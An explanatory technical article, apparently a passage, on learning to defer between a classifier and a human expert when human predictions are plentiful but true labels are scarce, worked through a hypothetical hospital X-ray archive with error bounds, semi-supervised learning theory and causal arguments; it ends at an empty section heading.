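# Learning to defer with many human predictions and few true labels

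## What learning to defer needs, and what is missing when true labels are scarce

Learning to defer is a machine learning method for dividing decisions between a human expert and a classifier, a program that sorts cases into a fixed set of categories. A second trained component decides whether the classifier or the human answers each new case. Researchers have applied the method to medical images and online content moderation, where neither the classifier nor the human is better on every case. It developed from learning with rejection, which *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick, 2026) traces to 1957. In learning with rejection, the classifier may decline a hard case for a fixed penalty, and training does not depend on who then handles the case. Learning to defer replaces the fixed penalty with one based on the human's accuracy, which varies from case to case and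 has to be learned from a record of the human's past answers.

*Who Should Predict?* (Mozannar, Lang and colleagues, 2023) describes training data for learning to defer as expensive to collect, because it must include both the human's answers and the correct ones. The two are rarely available in equal amounts. Hospitals and public agencies have years of recorded human decisions but far fewer verified outcomes.

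An imaginary hospital has 100,000 chest X-rays on file. A radiologist read each one and noted whether it showed pneumonia, but only 2,000 of the patients have a confirmed diagnosis. The input x is the X-ray, the true label y is the confirmed diagnosis, and the human prediction m is the radiologist's reading. The classifier h predicts a diagnosis h(x) from the X-ray. The rejector r sends the case to the radiologist when r(x) = 1 and leaves it to the classifier when r(x) = 0.

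Both y and m may come from radiologists, so they are easy to confuse. In an example from Mozannar and colleagues, y is a label that three or more radiologists agreed on, and m is the reading of one colleague who took no part in that consensus. CheXpert, a public collection of chest X-rays, roughly resembles the imaginary archive. According to *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert* (Mozannar and Sontag, 2020), it holds more than 224,000 images from 65,240 patients, with labels that software extracted from the radiology reports. Panels of radiologists labelled only 200 further patients for validation and 500 for a hidden test set. A label taken from a report records what the reporting radiologist thought, so it is closer to m than to y.

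### The system error and the ideal rule

A deferral system succeeds or fails as a team. Its system error is the share of cases that the team gets wrong:

L(h, r) = E[ (1 − r(x)) · 1{h(x) ≠ y} + r(x) · 1{m ≠ y} ]

Here E is the average over cases, and 1{…} equals 1 when the statement in braces is true and 0 otherwise. Only one of the two terms can be nonzero for any given patient. Suppose the rejector sends 400 of 1,000 patients to the radiologist, who misdiagnoses 12 of them, while the classifier misdiagnoses 48 of the other 600. The system error is 60 in 1,000, or 6%, regardless of how the radiologist would have done on the classifier's 600 patients.

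The best possible rejector follows from looking at one X-ray at a time. The most a classifier can do with x is name the most probable diagnosis, and it is then right with probability max P(y|x), the largest of the probabilities of the possible diagnoses. The radiologist is right with probability P(m=y|x). Whoever has the better chance should answer, so the ideal rule is to defer when

P(m=y|x) ≥ max P(y|x).

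Mozannar and Sontag proved that this rule, paired with the most-probable-diagnosis classifier, minimises the system error over all possible functions.

The classifier can be the better choice even on the cases where the human is most accurate. Suppose 60% of X-rays with a certain faint shadow come from patients with pneumonia, and the radiologist diagnoses 85% of the X-rays with that shadow correctly. The classifier can be right on at most 60% of them, so the rule defers to her. Among X-rays with clear lungs, suppose 98% come from healthy patients and the radiologist is right on 96%. The classifier can be right on 98% by predicting that they are all healthy, so it should keep these cases, although the radiologist is more accurate on them than on the faint shadows.

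A radiologist can beat a classifier that already makes the best use of the image only if she knows something the image does not contain. *Sample Efficient Learning of Predictors that Complement Humans* (Charusaie, Mozannar and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of the patient's medical records, which she may see and the classifier may not. Real classifiers fall short of this ideal because their training data and flexibility are limited, which gives further reasons to defer.

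### Joint and staged learning

Joint learning trains the classifier and the rejector together, choosing the pair (h, r) with the lowest system error. Staged learning first fits the classifier for its own accuracy on all cases, as if no human existed, then holds it fixed and fits the rejector. Newer papers often call the two approaches "one-stage" and "two-stage". In *Theory and Algorithms for Learning with Multi-Class Abstention and Multi-Expert Deferral* (2025), for example, the second stage leaves the prediction model unchanged and learns only the rejection model.

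Staged learning is convenient because each step is an ordinary classification problem, but it can do poorly when the classifier is too simple to handle every kind of case. Mozannar and Sontag describe a population of two groups in which the human is perfect on the larger one. A linear classifier trained for overall accuracy has to fit both groups and may separate the classes in neither. A jointly trained one can leave the larger group to the human and fit only the smaller. In 200 simulated trials built on this pattern, a version of their joint method that fitted the classifier only to cases the human had got wrong beat a staged baseline by 6.39 percentage points on average. The unmodified version only matched the baseline.

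With neural networks, joint and staged training can give nearly the same results. *Beyond Augmented-Action Surrogates for Multi-Expert Learning-to-Defer* (2026) compares training schedules for systems with 8, 16 and 32 experts. When the classifier and the deferral component were separate networks, joint and staged training were within a tenth of a percentage point of each other. Training the two components jointly in a shared network added 0.3 to 0.5 points.

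Both the joint search and the fitting of a rejector usually minimise a surrogate loss, a smooth substitute for the system error, chosen so that its minimiser over all possible functions agrees with the ideal classifier and rejector. The system error itself is hard to minimise because it changes in jumps, which gives a training algorithm no slope to follow. Mozannar and colleagues also proved that finding even a roughly accurate pair of linear rules is intractable in the worst case.

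In the surrogate loss that Mozannar and Sontag introduced, the model gives a score to each diagnosis and another to deferral. For each training case, one term of the loss pushes up the score of the true label y, and another pushes up the deferral score, but only if the reading m equals y. Both terms depend on y, so neither can be computed for the 98,000 patients with a reading but no diagnosis. If the hospital had kept the diagnosis and lost the reading, the first term could still be computed.

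### Three kinds of record

The relevant probabilities that an incomplete record can help estimate depend on what is missing. A fully observed case has x, m and y. A case without a true label has only x and m, and a case without a human prediction has only x and y. The number of fully observed cases is n_l, and the number without a true label is n_u. In the imaginary hospital, n_l = 2,000 and n_u = 98,000.

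| Record | P(x): which inputs occur | P(m∣x): what the human answers | P(y∣x): what the truth is | P(m=y∣x): how often the human is right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (x, m, y) | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| (x, m) | yes | yes | no | no |
| (x, y) | yes | no | yes | no |

The entries assume that all the records come from the same population of patients and that nothing else links m to y. Estimating the quantity in the last column requires the reading and the diagnosis of the same patient, so that one can be checked against the other. The ideal rule compares the quantities in the last two columns, and the (x, m) row provides neither, so human predictions alone cannot determine when to defer. The 98,000 readings do show which X-rays the hospital handles and how its radiologist reads them.

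### Two meanings of "unlabelled"

Most research on incomplete data for learning to defer deals with the bottom row of the table, and its terms can mislead readers interested in the middle row. Charusaie and colleagues divide their data into a "labeled" set of (x, y, m) and an "unlabeled" set of (x, y), so their unlabeled cases have the true label but lack the human prediction. They write n_u for the number of these cases, the same symbol used for cases that have a human prediction but no true label. Their usage suits their problem, because a hospital that installs a diagnostic system may already have a large public dataset with diagnoses but not know how its own radiologists perform.

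Other work also deals with scarce expert predictions, m. Mozannar and Sontag ran an experiment on "data without expert labels". *Probabilistic Learning to Defer* addresses the burden of having every expert annotate the whole training set. *Learning To Defer To A Population With Limited Demonstrations* (2025) starts from a handful of past decisions per expert and generates synthetic "expert labels" for the rest. In the X-ray archive, the true labels, y, are scarce instead, and "unlabelled" below means only that y is missing.

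The survey *AI, Meet Human* (2024) reports that staged learning does better than joint learning when the human has labelled only a small part of the data, because the classifier can still train on the full dataset. This result holds when y is known for every case, but it does not carry over to the X-ray archive, where 98 of every 100 cases lack the confirmed diagnosis that the classifier's own stage needs.

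Differences in notation are a smaller source of confusion. Mozannar and colleagues use h for the human and m for the classifier, the reverse of the notation here, so 1{m ≠ y} in their formulas marks a mistake by the classifier. *AI, Meet Human* also uses h for the human, but f for the classifier.

### Measuring how much data a class of models needs

A classifier that does well on 2,000 training cases may do badly on new patients. A generalisation bound guarantees, with high probability, that the error on new cases exceeds the training error, or the best achievable error, by no more than a stated amount. That amount depends on the number of training cases and on how flexible the class of candidate models is. The theory of deferral often uses two measures of flexibility.

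Rademacher complexity measures how well a class of rules can fit random labels. To calculate it for n X-rays, we replace the diagnoses with coin flips, +1 for pneumonia and −1 for healthy, and find the rule in the class that best matches the flips. The rule's score is its matches minus its mismatches, divided by n. The Rademacher complexity of a class H, written R_n(H), is the average score over many rounds of flipping. For example, suppose a class has only two rules, "always pneumonia" and "never pneumonia". With two X-rays, the flips agree half the time, and then one of the rules scores 1. Otherwise both score 0, so the complexity is 1/2. It falls to about 0.08 with 100 X-rays and 0.008 with 10,000, because the share of heads in a long run of flips is usually close to half. A class that can match any sequence of flips has complexity 1 however many X-rays there are.

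The number enters the guarantee directly. In the version that Mohri, in *Learning with Infinite Hypothesis Sets*, presents, with probability at least 1 − δ every rule h in the class satisfies

true error ≤ training error + R_n(H) + √( log(1/δ) / 2n ).

The VC dimension, named after Vladimir Vapnik and Alexey Chervonenkis, uses a count instead of coin flips. It is the largest number of points that a class of yes-or-no rules can label in every possible way. Suppose software reduces each X-ray to a single opacity score, and each rule in the class diagnoses pneumonia when the score falls inside some interval. These rules can give two X-rays with different scores all four combinations of diagnoses, but with three X-rays, no interval includes the lowest and highest scores without the middle one, so the VC dimension is 2. It is 3 for rules that divide a plane with a straight line, and p + 1 for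 linear rules on p features.

The count ignores how the data are distributed, so it is cruder than Rademacher complexity but often much easier to work out. It also gives an upper bound on Rademacher complexity. For a class of VC dimension d and n ≥ d cases, R_n(H) is at most √( 2d · log(en/d) / n ), where e is the base of the natural logarithm. For the interval rules, the bound is 0.44 with 100 cases and 0.06 with 10,000.

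Charusaie and colleagues used the VC dimension to bound how much worse staged learning can be than joint learning, even with unlimited data. For any class of classifiers with VC dimension d, some combination of patients and human expert makes the staged system's error at least 1/(d + 1) higher than the joint system's. For straight lines, that is 25 percentage points. They also showed that for well-chosen classes the gap is at most the rejector's VC dimension divided by the classifier's, so joint training helps little when the classifier is rich and the rejector is simple.

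Both measures work poorly for large neural networks. *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization* (2016) reports that many of them fit random labels perfectly, so their Rademacher complexity is near 1 and the bound guarantees nothing. Bounds of this kind are more informative for small classes, such as a linear rule on top of a frozen, pretrained network, which Mozannar and colleagues favour partly because labels for deferral are so expensive. Even then, a useful bound requires many true labels. A linear rule on 500 features from such a network has VC dimension 501. With the hospital's 2,000 confirmed diagnoses, the bound is above 1, which guarantees nothing, and with 100,000 it would be about 0.25.

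## What human predictions without true labels can and cannot determine

The 98,000 X-rays without a diagnosis can show where the radiologist and a classifier disagree, but not how often she is right. Under some assumptions, they can also help train the classifier. The derivations in the next four subsections follow from the definition of the system error or from textbook learning theory, except for results credited to a named paper. They use two diagnoses, 1 for pneumonia and 0 for healthy, unless the text mentions more.

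### Two hospitals with the same readings

Two hospitals could have identical collections of X-rays and readings even if every reading is correct at the first (y = m) and wrong at the second (y = 1 − m). The pairs (x, m) would be the same at both, so no number of them would be enough to tell the hospitals apart. Yet deferring every case would give a system error of zero at the first hospital and 100% at the second, so the first should always defer and the second never should.

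One confirmed diagnosis is enough to tell these hospitals apart, and no real radiologist is always wrong. But the same problem arises with a competent radiologist. Suppose she reads pneumonia on 90% of the X-rays with a certain shadow. The same readings could arise in two cases, and she is at least 90% accurate in both. In the first, 90% of the patients have pneumonia and she diagnoses every patient correctly. A classifier that sees only the shadow can be right on at most 90% of them, so the hospital should defer to her. In the second, all of the patients have pneumonia and she misses one in ten. A classifier that always predicts pneumonia would be right on all of them, so the hospital should not defer.

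To settle the question, the hospital has to check patients with this shadow whom she read as healthy, because they are all healthy in the first scenario and all sick in the second. Diagnoses for other kinds of X-ray may not help, since she may be better than the classifier on one kind and worse on another.

### Filling in the missing diagnoses with readings

Copying the radiologist's reading into each empty diagnosis field and training on all 100,000 cases as if they were fully observed rewards deferring everywhere. On the filled-in cases, the radiologist looks perfect because the training procedure compares m with itself, and the classifier is penalized whenever it disagrees with her, even when it is right.

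Suppose the radiologist is wrong on 30% of cases and the classifier on 10%, and their errors are independent. They disagree when exactly one of them is wrong, which happens in 0.3 × 0.9 + 0.7 × 0.1 = 34% of cases. Let s be the share of cases with a true label. Deferring every case appears to give an error rate of 0.3s, since the radiologist's mistakes show up only in labelled cases. Leaving every case to the classifier appears to give an error rate of 0.1s + 0.34(1 − s), or 0.34 − 0.24s, since every disagreement on an unlabelled case counts as a classifier error.

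| Share of cases with a true label | Apparent error of the radiologist | Apparent error of the classifier |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 0.6% | 33.5% |
| 50% | 15% | 22% |
| 63% | 18.9% | 18.9% |
| 100% | 30% | 10% |

The better classifier is chosen only when s exceeds about 0.63. The imaginary hospital, where s is 2%, would defer every case and triple its error. Discarding the 98,000 readings would work better, because the 2,000 confirmed diagnoses alone would almost certainly show that the classifier is more accurate. Giving the confirmed diagnoses extra weight would correct the choice only if each counted as much as more than 83 filled-in cases.

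The required share is higher when the human and the classifier are closer in accuracy. It equals D / (D + e_m − e_h), where D is the rate at which they disagree, e_m is the human's error rate, and e_h is the classifier's. If the radiologist were wrong on 12% of cases instead of 30%, the hospital would need true labels for 91%.

Self-training, a common way to use unlabelled data, fills in missing labels with the classifier's own predictions. This creates the opposite bias, because the classifier appears to make no errors on those cases. In the example, self-training would favour the classifier, which is the right choice, but with 2% of cases labelled it would still do so if the two error rates were swapped.

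### Only disagreements matter

Suppose the hospital starts by deferring every case, for an error of P(m ≠ y), and then hands some cases to the classifier. Where the two give the same diagnosis, handing the case over changes nothing. Where they differ, it adds an error if the radiologist was right and removes one if the classifier is right. Writing h and r for h(x) and r(x), this gives

L(h, r) = P(m ≠ y) + P(r = 0, h ≠ m, m = y) − P(r = 0, h ≠ m, h = y).

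In the example, only the radiologist is right on 7% of cases, and only the classifier is right on 27%. Handing every case to the classifier gives 0.30 + 0.07 − 0.27 = 0.10, the classifier's own error rate.

When only two diagnoses are possible, either h or m must be right whenever they differ. The last two probabilities in the formula therefore add up to P(r = 0, h ≠ m), which does not involve y. The hospital can use the 98,000 cases to measure this sum precisely for any classifier and rejector. It needs true labels only to find out which prediction is right when the two differ.

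The disagreement rate also limits how much deferral can change system error. For a given classifier, the best and worst possible ways of dividing the cases differ in system error by exactly that rate, here 34 percentage points. If it were 1%, the hospital could decide from the readings alone that a rejector was not worth building. Only about 680 of the 2,000 confirmed diagnoses fall on disagreements, and the other 1,320 don't help determine who should answer. A hospital that can still order confirmatory tests might therefore use them on disagreements, which a later section examines.

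The formula still holds with more than two diagnoses, but the radiologist and the classifier can then disagree and both be wrong. If the radiologist reads an X-ray as healthy and the classifier predicts pneumonia, but the patient has tuberculosis, it makes no difference who answers. Human predictions still show where the two disagree, but not in how many of those cases one of them is right, so two unknown rates have to be estimated from the true labels instead of one.

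Some training methods first reduce each fully observed case to a single mark, "defer" or "do not defer", and then learn the rejector from the marks. Charusaie and Samadi (2024), in *A Unifying Post-Processing Framework for Multi-Objective Learn-to-Defer Problems*, proved that such marks are not enough, even in unlimited supply. In one of their examples, a case gets the "defer" mark only when the human is right and the classifier is wrong. They compare two populations:

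| | Population 1 | Population 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Both right | 2/3 | 0 |
| Only the human right | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| Only the classifier right | 0 | 2/3 |
| Cases marked "defer" | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| Error if every case goes to the human | 0 | 2/3 |
| Error if no case goes to the human | 1/3 | 1/3 |

The marks look the same in both populations, but the best policy is to defer every case in the first and none in the second. (The paper gives 2/3 for never deferring in the first population, but its probabilities imply 1/3.) The proof also covers the other fixed ways of marking cases where both are right or both are wrong.

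Charusaie and Samadi conclude that a method should keep, for each case, whether the human was right and whether the classifier was right. With only two diagnoses, the disagreement formula shows that keeping m and h(x) beside the mark is also enough. An unmarked disagreement is then a win for the classifier, and an unmarked agreement is a tie. The unmarked cases are all agreements in the first population and all disagreements in the second. This does not work with three or more diagnoses, because the human and the classifier may both be wrong in an unmarked disagreement.

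### A limit that more readings cannot lift

If a classifier always outputs 0 and a radiologist always answers 1, the system outputs 1 when it defers and 0 when it does not. Its output therefore equals the rejector's output r(x), and its error is P(r(x) ≠ y). Learning when to defer is then ordinary classification, with the rejector as the classifier. The radiologist's readings are all identical and carry no information, so the 98,000 cases are equivalent to unlabeled X-rays.

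Textbook theory gives the worst-case rate for such a problem. If the class of rejectors has VC dimension d_R, the gap between the learned rejector's error and the best achievable error shrinks no faster than the order of √(d_R/n_l). This rate depends on the number of cases with a true label, n_l, but not on the number without one, n_u.

*Does Unlabeled Data Provably Help?* (Ben-David, Lu and Pál) proves a lower bound of this form for a learner that knows the distribution of inputs exactly, as if n_u were infinite. The construction has b groups of equal size, and the rules in the class can label the groups in any combination. Within each group the label is nearly a coin flip, with a slight lean towards 0 or 1. The learner can identify the groups from the inputs, but it needs enough labels from every group to learn which way each one leans. To come within ε of the best error with probability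 1 − δ, it needs on the order of (b + ln(1/δ))/ε² labels.

For a linear rejector on 500 features, which has VC dimension 501, the constants in their proof imply that some populations require more than 15,600 confirmed diagnoses to get reliably within one percentage point of the best error. The imaginary hospital has 2,000, and in those populations no number of extra readings would compensate for the missing diagnoses.

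The example of the constant radiologist is extreme because she and the classifier disagree on every case. But with any fixed classifier and two possible diagnoses, learning the rejector is still a classification problem on the cases where the human and the classifier disagree, and the label to predict is whether the human is right. If the disagreement rate is D, the worst-case gap is of order √(D·d_R/n_l). At 34% disagreement, this is about 0.58 times the gap at 100%. Labelled cases alone are enough to achieve this rate, so the reduction does not come from the extra readings. Assumptions about noise in the labels can give faster rates, as the section on error bounds explains.

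### Assumptions that connect inputs to labels

Semi-supervised learning means training on a few labelled cases and many unlabelled ones. Most of its theory concerns cases with only x, so it covers what the 98,000 X-rays could contribute if they had no readings. Balcan and Blum (2005) pointed out that standard learning theory assumes no connection between the distribution of inputs and the rule that assigns their labels, so even a learner who knows that distribution fully cannot exclude any rule in the class. They therefore added a compatibility score for how well a rule fits the inputs. The score might favour rules whose boundary avoids regions crowded with patients. Discarding the rules that score badly leaves a smaller class, which takes fewer labels to search.

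With the radiologist's readings, the hospital can run a compatibility test that it could not run with X-rays alone. Suppose it knows that she is wrong on at most 30% of cases and wants a classifier that is wrong on at most 10%. Two answers can differ only if at least one is wrong, so such a classifier disagrees with her on at most 40% of cases. The hospital can use the 98,000 readings to discard every classifier that disagrees more often. The test does not help choose the rejector, because it does not show whether the classifier or the radiologist is right when they disagree.

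Ben-David and colleagues object that the learner cannot verify a compatibility assumption. If the assumption is false, the learner may discard every good rule, and then no number of labels can correct the error.

The most common assumption of this kind is the cluster assumption. *Improved Generalization in Semi-Supervised Learning*, a survey by Mey and Loog (2022), defines it as the assumption that inputs in the same cluster are likely to share a label. A closely related assumption, low-density separation, is that the boundary between labels runs through a region with few inputs. Strong versions let the error approach its minimum exponentially fast in the number of labels n, instead of at the usual rate of 1/√n.

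The assumption that all patients in a cluster have the same diagnosis can help the classifier without helping the rejector. If it holds, a good classifier can identify the diagnosis, and the radiologist can at best match it. She is most useful where similar X-rays come from patients with different diagnoses and she knows something the image does not show. The rejector instead needs the assumption that when the classifier and radiologist disagree within a cluster, the same one is usually right. Suppose the X-rays form ten clusters, the 680 labelled disagreements divide evenly among them, and the better of the two is right in 79% of the disagreements in each cluster, as the classifier is overall in the example. A majority vote over a cluster's labelled disagreements then has less than a 1 in 100,000 chance of picking the wrong one. The unlabelled X-rays would be used to find the clusters.

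Clusters can also mislead a learner. In one example from Ben-David and colleagues, the inputs for each label follow a bell-shaped distribution, and one distribution is wider than the other. The best cut-off between them has an error of about 17%, compared with about 21% for a cut-off at the point of lowest density. A learner that ignored the unlabelled data would find the better cut-off with enough labels.

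Singh, Nowak and Zhu (2008), in *Unlabeled Data*, tried to reconcile the positive and negative results on semi-supervised learning. In their model, the inputs come from several overlapping or separate components, and the best prediction varies smoothly within each component. When the components are separate, enough labelled data will eventually make the unlabelled data unnecessary, however narrow the gap between components. Before that point, semi-supervised learning can do much better than supervised learning, and for some problems its error falls faster. This suggests that the benefit is greatest when there are enough unlabelled cases to reveal the components but too few labelled ones to do so. An archive with 98,000 unlabelled cases and 2,000 labelled ones could be in that position. The rejector would benefit only if the boundaries between components were also where the better choice switches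 between the human and the model.

Without such assumptions, the possible reduction in the number of labels needed is often small. Ben-David and colleagues studied cut-offs on a single score, such as the opacity score of an X-ray, when some cut-off separates the labels perfectly. The labelled cases narrow the cut-off to the gap between the highest score with one label and the lowest score with the other. A learner that knows the distribution of scores can place the cut-off so that half the patients in the gap fall on each side, which halves the number of labels needed. They conjectured that, for any class of rules, knowing the distribution reduces this number by at most a constant factor.

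The conjecture is false in general, and *Unlabeled Data Does Provably Help* is among the papers that argue against it. Mey and Loog describe an intuitive case in which all inputs lie on an unknown closed curve in the plane, and each half of the curve has a different label. Unlabelled inputs trace the curve, so a learner that has them only needs to find the two points where the label changes. A supervised learner has to consider every possible curve, a class with infinite VC dimension, so it cannot guarantee success with any fixed number of labels. This example assumes a connection between the curve and the labels, but other examples in the survey do not. For classes of finite VC dimension, such as linear rejectors, modified versions of the conjecture hold, although the constant can grow with the VC dimension.

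### Whether the inputs are causes or effects

Schölkopf, Janzing and colleagues (2012), in *On Causal and Anticausal Learning*, proposed that causal direction can indicate when unlabelled inputs will help. If x causes y, they assume that the process turning x into y does not depend on which inputs occur. P(x) then contains no information about P(y|x), so more inputs cannot improve the estimate of P(y|x). If y causes x, the distribution of inputs reflects both how common each label is and what inputs it produces, so it may contain information about P(y|x). For example, a writer's intention to write a 7 causes the image of the digit. Pneumonia causes shadows on an X-ray, so the hospital's archive may also help. Unlabelled records of age, smoking and family history probably won't help predict a disease, because these are possible causes of it.

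The researchers tested the idea on published benchmarks. In nine regression datasets where the inputs mainly caused the target, unlabelled data did not significantly reduce the error (p = 0.65). In seven where the target caused some of the inputs, it reduced the error every time (p = 0.016, the lowest value the test can give with seven datasets). Self-training also did not help significantly on three causal classification datasets, but it helped on several others. The evidence is modest because there are few datasets and the researchers sorted them by their own judgement. *From Statistical to Causal Learning* (2022) cites similar results for natural language processing.

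*On the Role of Priors in Bayesian Causal Learning* (Geiger and Kern, 2025) derives the negative half of the argument from Bayes' rule. In its model, one set of parameters describes the distribution of causes and another describes the mechanism that produces the effect. If the learner's initial beliefs about the two sets are independent, only labelled cases change its beliefs about the mechanism. If the initial beliefs are connected, unlabelled inputs also change those beliefs, but only through the assumed connection.

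The causal argument applies to P(y|x), but a classifier's error also depends on P(x). Mey and Loog note that unlabelled inputs can therefore reduce the error even when they carry no information about P(y|x). For instance, a linear classifier that cannot fit every kind of X-ray can use unlabelled X-rays to learn which kinds are common and fit those best.

Human predictions can make unlabelled cases informative about the label, because a reading may be an effect of the disease. In *Semi-supervised learning, causality, and the conditional cluster assumption*, von Kügelgen, Mey and colleagues (2019) studied data that contain both causes and effects of the label, such as risk factors and symptoms. They showed that any information unlabelled cases provide about the label is in how the effects depend on the causes. In their thought experiment, the effect is a noisy copy of the label y. Learning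 to predict the copy from the causes is then much like learning to predict y, so unlabelled cases are nearly as informative as labelled ones.

A doctor's diagnosis resembles such a copy when it draws on signs of an illness the patient already has. If x contains only risk factors, more records of x alone would not help a classifier learn P(y|x), but records of (x, m) might help a great deal. A forecast that the doctor makes before the patient falls ill is different because it cannot be an effect of the illness.

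Even if the doctor's readings are a good copy of the true labels, using them as labels requires an assumption about their errors, as the two hospitals with identical readings show. The classifier can learn from m if the errors are rare or follow a known pattern. Training the rejector requires knowing the pattern, because the rejector must compare the doctor's accuracy with the classifier's on each kind of patient. If the doctor were wrong at the same known rate whatever the patient's features and true condition, a hospital could calculate P(y|x) from P(m|x) and derive the deferral rule from the two. If her error rate varies between kinds of patient, the hospital needs true labels to find out where she is less reliable.

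## How the sample split enters the deferral error bound

Generalisation bounds can show how much each kind of case contributes to learning. Charusaie and colleagues proved one for learning to defer from complete and incomplete cases, but their incomplete cases have the true label and lack the human prediction. Imagine a second hospital with a confirmed diagnosis for 101,000 X-rays, of which its radiologist has read only 1,000. Here n_l, the number of fully observed cases, is 1,000. The other 100,000 cases have only x and y, and we write their number as n_y because n_u already stands for the number of cases without a true label.

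### The staged and joint bounds

Proposition 1 compares a staged procedure with a joint one. The staged procedure fits the classifier on the n_y cases without a reading and the rejector on the n_l fully observed cases. The joint procedure fits both on the n_l cases and does not use the n_y cases.

The proposition assumes two possible diagnoses and independent random samples from one population. It also assumes that the class of candidate classifiers, H, contains the best possible classifier, which outputs the more probable diagnosis for every X-ray.

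Let R be the class of candidate rejectors, (h*, r*) the best pair in the two classes, and e_m the human's error rate, P(m ≠ y). R_n(·) is the Rademacher complexity of a class on n cases, and C is an unspecified constant. With probability at least 1 − δ, the staged system's error is at most

L(h*, r*) + R_{n_y}(H) + 2R_{n_l}(R) + 2 min{ e_m, R_{n_l·e_m/2}(R) } + C√( log(1/δ) / min(n_l, n_y) ) + e_m · exp(−n_l·e_m²/2),

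and the joint system's error is at most

L(h*, r*) + R_{n_l}(H) + 2R_{n_l}(R) + 2R_{n_l·e_m/2}(R) + C√( log(1/δ) / n_l ) + e_m · exp(−n_l·e_m/2).

The important difference is in the second term. Under staged learning, the classifier's complexity falls as the number of cases with only a diagnosis grows (100,000 here). Under joint learning, it falls as the number of cases that also have a reading grows (1,000 here). The rejector's complexity falls as n_l grows in both bounds, because no procedure can compare the radiologist with the classifier on X-rays she has not read. In slides for a talk on the paper, Charusaie and colleagues describe the benefit of staging as having n_u (their symbol for n_y) in the bound instead of n_l, but this is true only of the classifier's term.

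### Why the class must contain the best classifier

Staged learning trains the classifier on all patients, but the system uses it only on those the rejector does not defer. A classifier 2 percentage points worse than its benchmark overall might be 10 points worse on patients who are not deferred and 8 points better on those who are, with both differences measured as shares of all patients. This cannot happen if the benchmark is the best possible classifier, because no classifier using the same inputs beats it on any group of patients that a rejector can pick out. The classifier is then at most 2 points worse on the patients who are not deferred, so the usual guarantee for classification also applies to the system.

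The argument also holds when H does not contain the best possible classifier. If the lowest error rate in H exceeds the best possible error rate by a, the staged bound grows by at most a, but the classifier can still learn from all n_y cases.

### The terms in the human's error rate

The proof bounds the rejector's complexity by treating the classifier's mistakes and the human's mistakes separately. The human makes about n_l·e_m mistakes in the sample. The term with n_l·e_m/2 covers samples with at least half that many mistakes, and the exponential term covers samples with fewer.

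The staged and joint bounds are printed with different exponentials, for reasons unrelated to how staged and joint learning differ. The staged proof uses Hoeffding's inequality, which gives the exponent n_l·e_m²/2. The joint bound restates a theorem from Mozannar and Sontag, whose proof uses a Chernoff bound and gives n_l·e_m/8. Charusaie and colleagues print n_l·e_m/2 for the joint bound, which neither proof supports. The factor in front of each exponential also differs between the main text and the appendix. For the staged bound, it is e_m in the main text, which agrees with the steps of the proof, but 1 in the appendix. For the joint bound, it is e_m in the main text and e_m/2 in the appendix.

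These discrepancies hardly affect the result, because with 1,000 cases and a 10% human error rate, the largest version of the exponential term is 0.007. The cap of e_m inside the minimum matters more. Only the staged bound includes it, but the joint proof would support it too. If both bounds had the cap and the same exponential, they would differ only in the classifier's term whenever n_y is at least n_l.

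In both printed bounds, the complexity term grows as the human becomes more accurate, until it reaches the cap, because n_l·e_m/2 falls. This growth comes from a loose step in the proof. If the human errs on u of the n_l cases, the proof multiplies the complexity on those u cases by u/n_l, but then replaces this fraction with 1. For rejectors of VC dimension d_R, the complexity on u cases is of order √(d_R/u). Keeping the fraction gives a term of order √(d_R·u)/n_l, which averages at most √(d_R·e_m/n_l) and so shrinks as the human improves.

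The same step explains the generalisation bound of Mozannar and colleagues, in which the human's error rate appears to reduce the sample size. Their bound covers linear classifiers and rejectors on p features:

true system error ≤ training error + [ (K_h + K_r) · p · √(2 log p) + 10√(log(2/δ)) ] / √(n·e_m).

K_h and K_r limit the size of the classifier's and rejector's coefficients, and the absolute values of each patient's features sum to at most 1. The proof starts from the theorem of Mozannar and Sontag and uses the smallest sample size in that theorem for the denominator of every term. With a radiologist who errs on 10% of cases, 2,000 fully observed cases count as 200. If the proof kept the fraction u/n, the denominator would be √n, and the human's accuracy would not reduce the value of the data.

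The bound also has a gap, because its proof measures the complexity of the raw scores instead of the yes-or-no decisions. Halving every coefficient therefore halves the first part of the numerator without changing any decision. Repeated halving would remove almost all dependence on the number of features, which cannot be right for linear rules. Dividing K_h and K_r by the margins, the smallest absolute scores that the paper's assumptions allow, would address the problem.

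Mozannar and colleagues use the bound to argue for an exact search over linear rules, which reaches a lower training error than minimising a surrogate loss. A hospital could calculate the bound from its own data and an estimate of e_m, because the bound starts from the training error rather than, as in Proposition 1, the best achievable error, which the hospital does not know.

### A worked example

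Suppose the second hospital's classifiers have VC dimension d_H = 100, its rejectors have d_R = 10, and its radiologist errs on 10% of cases. Replacing each complexity R_n with √(d/n), which drops constants and logarithms, and applying the cap to both bounds gives these values:

| Term | Joint | Staged |
|---|---|---|
| Classifier's complexity | 0.32 | 0.03 |
| Rejector's complexity | 0.20 | 0.20 |
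| Human's mistakes | 0.20 | 0.20 |

Staging cuts the classifier's term by nine-tenths and does not change the others. Another 900,000 diagnosed X-rays would lower that term only from 0.03 to 0.01. The radiologist would have to read 40,000 X-rays to lower the rejector's complexity to 0.03. Charusaie and colleagues therefore give both methods the same order of fully observed cases, log(1/ε)/ε², to guarantee an error within ε of the best.

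The benefit also depends on the classifier being more complex than the rejector. If the two VC dimensions were swapped, staging would lower the classifier's term from 0.10 to 0.01, while the rejector's complexity would contribute 0.63.

With the constants restored, neither bound is much use at this sample size. The VC formula for Rademacher complexity gives a classifier term of 0.81 for joint learning and 0.13 for staged learning, and a rejector term of 0.33 for both. (The factor of 2 before the rejector's complexity cancels here because the paper scores rejectors as 0 or 1 instead of −1 or +1, which halves their complexity.) With the human's term included, the joint bound exceeds 1, so it guarantees nothing. At 95% confidence, the staged bound guarantees only that the error is within about 84 percentage points of the best.

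Staged learning's smaller upper bound does not prove that its error is smaller. A proof would have to show that the joint system's error must exceed the staged bound. For example, if some pair in the two classes makes no errors, the joint system's error is, by textbook theory, on the order of (d_H + d_R)/n_l, or 0.11 here, far below the joint column's total of 0.72.

The comparison also assumes the joint learner does not use the 100,000 cases without a reading, although it could pretrain its classifier on them. Experiments are better evidence than this comparison, and staged learning outperformed joint learning in the paper's CIFAR-10 test when few images had human predictions, as a later section describes.

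Mozannar and Sontag compare upper bounds in a similar way. Their bound includes a term for the human's mistakes. An earlier bound for learning with rejection has no such term, and they take this difference as evidence that deferral needs more data. The extra term may come partly from the proof method.

### The cost of staging

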